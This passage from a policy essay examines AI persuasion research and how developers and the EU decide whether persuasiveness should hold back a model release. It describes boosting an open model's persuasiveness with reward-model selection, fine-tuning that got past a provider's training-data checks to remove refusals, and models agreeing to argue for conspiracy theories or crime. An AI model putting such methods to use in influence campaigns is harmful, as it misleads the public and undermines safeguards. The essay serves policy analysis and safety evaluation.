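The choice of instructions mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted participants' views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's own views before arguing, worked less well than the simple instruction. Across all the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

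This advice doesn't suit every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. The instruction nearly halved the persuasive effect of GPT-5, which without it tended to end with practical suggestions such as calling a state representative. An operator would have to test instructions on each new model, which is easy only for those who can measure the results.

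### How a reward model picks a reply

The biggest gain for open models came from a method that leaves the persuading model unchanged. If a participant objects that rent controls would drive landlords out of the market, for example, the model drafts twelve replies. A second model, called a reward model, uses the conversation so far to predict how persuasive each draft would be, and the participant sees only the draft with the highest score. The process repeats each time the participant answers.

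Hackenburg and colleagues built the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o to predict a participant's final opinion from an unfinished conversation. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew the participant's opinion before and after.

A simplified calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the persuasive value of possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of *ρ* with the true values. Choosing the best-scoring of *k* drafts then improves the average reply by

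*ρσm*ₖ,

where *m*ₖ is the expected highest value in *k* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so eight more drafts add only 15% to the gain. A better reward model (higher *ρ*) or more varied drafts (higher *σ*) would help more.

The formula also fits the finding that using a reward model to select replies added 2.3 points to the open models' persuasiveness but only 0.6 on average to the closed models'. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from.

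The team also tried a simpler method, training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Selection raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 5.9 points to 9.0. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 8.6 in the same experiment.

### Restricting only the largest models

Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a good laptop, and is about the same size as the models that the CopyCop network probably used. Outside estimates suggest that Meta trained it with roughly a fiftieth of the computing power used for GPT-4o. Based on the general trend, a gap of that size would make it 2.7 points less persuasive, but selection added 3.0 points. A law that restricted only models above some level of training computation would therefore exempt a system as persuasive as one it restricted.

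However, the small model relied on a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could refuse that service to a propagandist. An operator could try to train an open model to do the scoring instead, but the researchers did not test how well that would work.

The operator would also need thousands of conversations with measured results. Paying participants for nine minutes in each of 56,283 conversations would cost roughly £100,000 at about £12 an hour, the rate in AISI's later experiments, before any other expense. A state could easily pay that, but a small marketing firm might not.

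Large models also remained more persuasive. With the same kind of selection, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 12.7 points, almost four more than the small Llama. Not releasing the best models openly could deny attackers that difference for a while, but only if the companies that host those models also refused to let them argue for political causes. In these experiments, the companies mostly did not refuse. In one of Chen and colleagues' two experiments, the chatbots always argued the side they had been given, and in the other they did so in all but one conversation.

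I would therefore treat model size as a poor guide to persuasive risk.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings were close to those of two professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not.

The more persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version of GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

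AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the research, suggests that a model under pressure to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and fall back on weaker material. The falsehoods would then be a side effect of producing so many facts, and two results support this. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

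The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost five percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

To estimate what a determined campaign could do, the team looked for the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, personal details and post-training. These had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. A campaign that wanted only to persuade people could therefore spread a good deal of misinformation without telling the models to make false claims.

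Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In AISI's later experiments, described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, how often a partner's claims were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought that partner had lied.

### Debaters and canvassers

In those later experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, AISI and its partners compared six newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with skilled people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

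| Human persuaders | Their effect | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over uncoached debaters was 6.0 points when the researchers compared them only with AI conversations from the same experiment, as they did for the coached ones.)

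For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved by one point, which was too small a change to be sure of.

Slowing the AI down removed its lead completely. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers made some of the models wait about as long as a debater and write about as much. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the team adjusted the target every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations already finished, the next target was

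(*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*).

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first quarter of its conversations and the goal was 51, its new target was (51 − 15)/0.75, or 48 words.

Under these limits the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a margin of error of less than two points. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, which suggests that the AI was more persuasive without the limits mainly because it made more claims. The experiment's rules may have exaggerated its natural advantage a little, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

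In a covert operation, a forum account that instantly replies with 300 words of statistics would not look like an ordinary person's. To pass as human, the model would have to write shorter messages and wait before posting them, which would remove its advantage over champion debaters. It would still be about twice as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public, and it could talk to thousands of people at once.

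In September 2026 the researchers asked participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points.

### Signatures and money

People who change their minds in a survey don't necessarily act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. People who had talked to a persuasive model were more likely to sign than people who had discussed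 a neutral subject, by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and 19.7 points in the second.

The researchers found no correlation between how much a strategy changed opinions and how much it increased signing. Concentrating on facts about the issue did well at changing opinions but raised signing by only 16.2 points, the smallest increase among the eight strategies. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from letting the model combine all the other strategies.

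Most of the opinion change came from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. Experiments that measure only belief change could therefore miss a tactic useful to influence operations. An operator who wants to flood a public consultation could have a model persuade real sympathisers to write in. Detectors of machine-written text would not flag these letters, because people would have written them.

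AISI also measured donations in its comparison with canvassers. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

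*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes this as more than three times as effective. The ratio compares only the increases over what people would have given anyway, so the total amounts given were closer together. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

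### Campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues used advertisements as their benchmark because political campaigns mostly reach voters that way. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so their figures are not comparable with points on AISI's scale. When the policy was lower in-state university fees for immigrants without legal status, four models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement of under a minute.

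On the minimum wage, the second issue, the models moved opinion by 13.6 percentage points and the advertisement moved it by 5.9. This comparison is weaker because the video failed to play and the researchers had to adapt a figure from an earlier study. That study found no significant difference between an older model and human persuasion, so models seem to have improved.

Even on immigration, an advertisement would match the models' total effect if it reached one and a half times as many people. That seems easy to achieve, since an advertisement can be shown to everyone watching a football match, while a chatbot can only persuade people who reply to it.

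### From one conversation to a population

These experiments are strong evidence for premise 1. In a written conversation with someone who is paying attention, current models are more persuasive than every group of people the researchers tested, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a canvasser paid £140 an hour. The models' effect on public opinion is much less certain, because the participants were paid, had agreed to talk, and heard nobody argue the other side before they gave their answers. AISI says there is little evidence so far that anyone has used such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

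If a campaign in a referendum with 10 million voters persuaded 5% of them to have one conversation with a leading model, it would reach 500,000 people. The 5% is an assumption, because the experiments do not measure how many people would do this outside a paid survey.

The immediate effect on those 500,000 people might be 12.9 points, as in AISI's comparison with experts. If it faded at about the same rate as GPT-4o's effect in the earlier experiments, roughly 40% of it, or 5.2 points, would remain after a month. If opinions are spread evenly along the scale, with 1% of people at each point, and everyone above 50 votes yes, a shift of 5.2 points would move 5.2% of the 500,000 from below 50 to above it. That is 26,000 people, or 0.26% of all voters.

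The same calculation gives the number of voters who would change sides under other assumptions.

| Share of voters who have a conversation | Vote on the same day | Vote a month later | Vote ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,900 | 5,200 | 1,900 |
| 5% | 64,500 | 26,000 | 9,500 |
| 20% | 258,000 | 104,000 | 38,000 |

If the campaign would otherwise lose by 49.5% to 50.5%, it needs just over 50,000 people to change sides. With a month to go, it would have to talk with nearly a million voters, almost one in ten. By comparison, the Zurich accounts posted fewer than 1,800 comments in about four months.

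The assumption about how opinions are distributed could be wrong in either direction. On an obscure policy, many people may sit near the middle, so more of them would switch sides. In a contest between two familiar parties, fewer probably would. A rival campaign using the same model could cancel much of the effect. But a campaign could also talk to the same people repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of several conversations add up.

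For most propagandists, the hard part would be getting a million people to talk. The same problem limited the operations OpenAI caught, and it supports the doubts about premise 2, the claim that producing text is what limits attackers.

A company that owns a popular chatbot would not have this problem, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If it chose to favour one side, the larger figures in the table would become much more plausible. This strengthens the case for open weights as a safeguard against slanted models.

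### What the researchers released

For the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code and aggregated data but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. Their data availability statement doesn't cover the reward model or the retrained Llama models, so readers can't tell from it whether outsiders can get them. For the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues put all their code and data online.

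In its comparison of models with experts, AISI was more explicit about the risk of misuse. It released the code, enough data to reproduce the results, and 24 example conversations. It withheld the other transcripts because they often contain personal information and because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasive model.

That second reason is sound, because reward models are trained on labelled conversations, which are expensive to collect. Withholding them also does fairly little harm to science, because other researchers can still check the statistics, although they cannot read most of the conversations to see whether the software counted and rated the claims correctly. Withholding them gives only limited protection, since the papers explain the method and anyone with about £100,000 to pay participants could collect a similar set.

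## Company and EU rules on whether persuasion can hold back a release

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI had a rule against releasing any model that rated high enough for persuasion. It dropped the rule before any model triggered it. Google and the European Union have since adopted their own rules, and in 2026 OpenAI added persuasion back to one of its lists of risks, but without a threshold. These documents are relevant to premise 6, that the harm avoided outweighs the lost benefits of openness, because each records how much persuasion a developer thinks would justify withholding a model.

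### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's rules for dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework (2023), covered four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act on their own, and persuasion. Staff would rate each model on each risk, first without safeguards and then with them.

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model can produce any persuasion within its ability with almost none. It therefore defined the levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could match.

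| Level | What the model can match or do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Comparable to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
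| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could help someone control a state or extract its secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower on every risk with its safeguards in place. If the model still rated critical with those safeguards, OpenAI had to stop developing it. If it rated high, OpenAI could add safeguards or offer it only to trusted customers, and then rate it again. The company's leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

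On paper, then, persuasion alone could hold back a release. The weak point was the large gap between the medium and high levels. In the UK AI Security Institute's later experiments, models were more persuasive than elite debaters, and so well above an ordinary person. But winning over one listener at a time does not make a model a country-wide change agent, and OpenAI did not explain how to recognise one. It also assumed that a persuasive model's output would spread at little cost. The propaganda campaigns it later caught suggest that reaching readers is hard even when text is cheap to produce.

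### How OpenAI rated its models

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the model borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in every other category. Because a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, persuasion alone made GPT-4o medium risk overall.

The rating came from an experiment on political opinions, in which OpenAI compared GPT-4o articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, just enough to cross a threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

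OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice as low. It tested the voice on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race, and measured changes in which party they said they would support. Recordings of GPT-4o had 78% of the effect of recordings of people, and spoken conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with people. When OpenAI surveyed participants again a week later, the effect was 0.8% for conversations with GPT-4o and −0.72% for its recordings.

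Later models were also rated medium for persuasion. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reported that rating for o1, and in February 2025 OpenAI gave the same rating to deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. By then OpenAI was using three persuasion tests. One compared the model's rebuttals with those of people. The other two were games in which the model tried to get GPT-4o to donate money or say a secret word. Because the target in these games was another model, the results are weak evidence of how well a model could persuade voters.

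OpenAI also had doubts about its approach and wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. It noted that deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign, however persuasive its arguments, and that the real risk depends on how a campaign personalises, distributes and repeats its messages over time.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Less than two months later, persuasion was gone from the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A risk now has to meet five criteria:

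- There is a plausible path from the model's ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it on the same scale, or at the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

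OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit its criteria and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but it did not discuss each criterion. Persuasion fits some of them fairly well. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts opinions, although they can't yet estimate how much harm those shifts would do to a country. Holding a million tailored conversations at almost no cost would have been impossible in 2021. It is less clear whether the harm is reversible. Changes of opinion mostly fade within months, but a government elected because of a temporary shift stays in office for years. A very persuasive campaign might also convince people that nothing needed correcting.

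Severity is the hardest criterion to meet. A manipulated referendum may cause no deaths, and its economic damage would be hard to estimate. OpenAI's definition therefore excludes most harm to democracy unless it leads to mass casualties or enormous losses. This exclusion reflects OpenAI's choice of which harms to cover and does not imply that models are unpersuasive.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assigned persuasion to three other safeguards: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and cited its support for C2PA, an industry group working on ways to record where digital content came from. It did not include persuasion in its "research categories", a list of risks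 that it was studying and might track later.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the institute that helped build Grover, called it a mistake to downgrade persuasion when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that the change ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies downgrading risks just as their models came close to posing them.

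An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping with a weapon. The point about ambiguity is strong, because a model that argues well can also help someone quit smoking or give up a conspiracy theory, and a developer can't easily remove the skill and keep those uses. But developers should allow for that ambiguity by setting a high threshold for holding back a release instead of having none.

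### The European Code of Practice

European regulators seemed to be moving in the same direction that April. Goldman and Kahn noted that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI because it made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version, published in July 2025, was stricter about manipulation. According to CSET, it requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

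ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must also write scenarios of how each risk could occur in practice. For manipulation, a developer might describe a firm that uses its model to run thousands of false accounts before an election. The developer then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and reassess until every risk is acceptable.

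A finding about persuasion could therefore delay a release under the Code, but the developer makes that finding and judges whether the risk is acceptable. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits the developer's discretion somewhat, since signatories accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art. A company that tested persuasion only by having its model trick another model would find its testing hard to defend, because researchers have now run experiments on tens of thousands of people.

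The Code is also a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. That chapter contains the duty to assess manipulation and applies only to developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta, whose open Llama models the CopyCop propaganda network probably used, refused. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it has not made the Code's promise to assess manipulation.

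### Google's threshold

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's rules. It set a "critical capability level" for manipulation, the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

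This threshold is closer to something researchers can measure than a country-wide change agent is, although "substantially" still needs a number. Google DeepMind (2026) described the threshold as exploratory in March 2026, when it published a study of how to test for manipulation. The researchers recorded people's attitudes and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group had no AI, one talked to a model instructed to manipulate them, and one talked to a model without such explicit instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again and gave people a chance to act on them. This let them separate efficacy (how well manipulation works) from propensity (how often a model tries it).

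The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the release of a model that has reached the threshold only if Google judges that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google may consider what other public models can do, because its release adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and its weakness is that each developer can justify a release by pointing to the developer before it.

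Google must also protect the model's weights from theft, judge that its existing security is adequate, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Its rules therefore allow open weights for a model past the manipulation threshold if Google still considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The same version added lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, so that Google can act on significant risks before they become critical. It added none for manipulation, though Google does set alert thresholds that should warn its staff when a model is getting close to the critical level.

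### A doubling that Google's test could not confirm

An alert is unreliable if the test behind it is weak. Google found that its Gemini 3 Pro model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier versions did, but found no evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, read the results differently. On one measure, the odds that a person switched sides were more than double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the test had too few data points to distinguish this from chance. They thought the most likely explanation was that the newer model was both better at persuasion and more willing to attempt it.

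A short calculation gives a sense of how many people such a test needs. Suppose 5% of people switch sides after talking to the old model, and the new model doubles the odds, which raises the share to 9.5%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, the number of people required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

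This comes to about 510 people per group. With 100 per group, the test would miss the doubling about three times in four, and the company could then truthfully report finding no significant increase.

A large enough test is cheap. At the £12 an hour that the UK AI Security Institute paid, nine-minute conversations with 1,020 people would cost less than £2,000 in wages. Detecting smaller differences would take more people, but the cost would still be tiny compared with that of training a leading model. Persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, as the anonymous researcher said, mainly because it is hard to decide how much is too much.

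### A listed risk with no tiers

OpenAI signed the EU Code, so it could not leave manipulation out altogether. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under the Code and California's law on advanced AI. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples.

OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. For cyberattacks, the tiers run from help that anyone could find online to a model that discovers and exploits unknown flaws in critical systems by itself. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. It believes monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than tests before release.

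OpenAI's general rule, which also covers manipulation, is that it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But it decides what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each risk, and it has no tiers for manipulation, so it is hard to see what test result would lead OpenAI to hold back a model for being too persuasive.

Anthropic has also been reluctant to set a threshold for persuasion. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but that the ability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. It still has to assess manipulation for the models it offers in Europe because it signed the Code.

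### What monitoring can and cannot replace

The best argument for OpenAI's preference is that a test before release can't measure most of what makes a propaganda campaign succeed. The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI caught did best when they reached an audience someone else had built. Laboratory conversations could not have predicted which newspapers would print an invented journalist's articles, but an investigator who can read the operators' requests might find out.

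Monitoring can be slow, however. The Iranian operators published articles for about fifteen months before OpenAI exposed them. Monitoring also depends on recognising abuse, and users can disguise it. The Zurich researchers who secretly used models to argue with Reddit users had told the models that those users had consented. Monitoring customers also does not protect the public from a developer that slants its own chatbot.

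A developer can both test a model's persuasiveness and monitor its use. Test results could help it decide how closely to monitor a new model, or whether to let customers train the model further. In AISI's experiments, GPT-4o became markedly more persuasive over seven months of updates. A company that learned this in advance could have assigned more investigators to political uses.

### Whether a model agrees to persuade

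Developers can also train a model to refuse. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests how often models refuse. It measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, because it would be unethical to test on real people how well a model recruits terrorists.

The researchers used 600 automatically generated statements, which they checked by hand. These fell into six categories, from harmless opinions about cake to conspiracy theories and incitement to violent crime. The researchers told the model under test to persuade someone of each statement. A second model played that person and started out strongly opposed, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion.

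To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages. The judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. They also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), where *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected from chance. The kappa was 0.66, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. On the most harmful topics, the judge agreed with people only 77% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

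The models differed widely. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in most of the clearly harmful cases, and Claude Opus 4 did so in around 30%. Models that would refuse to help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was among the most cautious and refused nearly every request on topics such as human trafficking and torture. Its caution offers limited protection, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove it with further training.

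Hosted models were vulnerable too. The researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o further, with a method designed to get past the checks on training data. Its refusal rate on the harmful topics fell from 10–40% to 0–3%.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) disclosed their findings to Google, which began work on the problem. Their paper, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, reports that by August 2025 the latest Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions than earlier versions.

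The improvement did not last. When Kowal and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro complied with harmful requests about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one, so a customer could remove most of the refusals by choosing the low setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost none of the clearly harmful requests on any setting. Developers can evidently train a model not to comply, but Google's models improved and then got worse between releases.

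Tests with conspiracy theories are a better guide to whether a model will write propaganda than tests with incitement to murder, and even the careful companies had done less about conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, although earlier models had refused almost none. *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, a small student project by Begmuratov, tested four open-weight models on 100 conspiracy theories. The models argued for the theories 85% to 100% of the time, and the safety training of small models was weaker in Uzbek.

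A 100% refusal rate would be the wrong goal for political requests in general, because a campaign volunteer who wants help arguing for lower taxes is doing nothing wrong. Refusals can block the most extreme requests, but they can't separate honest political persuasion from an influence operation, since a fake account could post the same text as the volunteer.

### The open weights that nobody could monitor

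In August 2025, four months after dropping persuasion from its framework, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. The release made it hard to rely on monitoring, the company's preferred approach, and left OpenAI unable to enforce its limits on political campaigning with these models.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI counts publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new review, and expects its testers to train the model further, as an attacker would. OpenAI did this with the larger gpt-oss model for biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the retrained model was still below the "high" threshold in both areas. The framework did not require such a test for persuasion, because persuasion was no longer a tracked risk.

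This left a gap in OpenAI's policy, because the company had moved persuasion from testing to monitoring and then released the gpt-oss models, which it could not monitor. The practical harm may have been small, because capable open models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were already available, and a propagandist who could run gpt-oss could run one of those. A persuasion test might well have supported the decision to release them.

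The test would have been informative only if it had included improvements an attacker could make. AISI's work with reward models showed that an unmodified open model's score can be far too low. OpenAI already accounts for improvements by attackers when it tests for biology and cybersecurity risks.

In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to consider how it distributes a model when it chooses safeguards, but its preferred safeguard against manipulation is unavailable once the weights are public. For its next open model, OpenAI would still need either a persuasion test with a threshold or a reason to think that the test and threshold are unnecessary.
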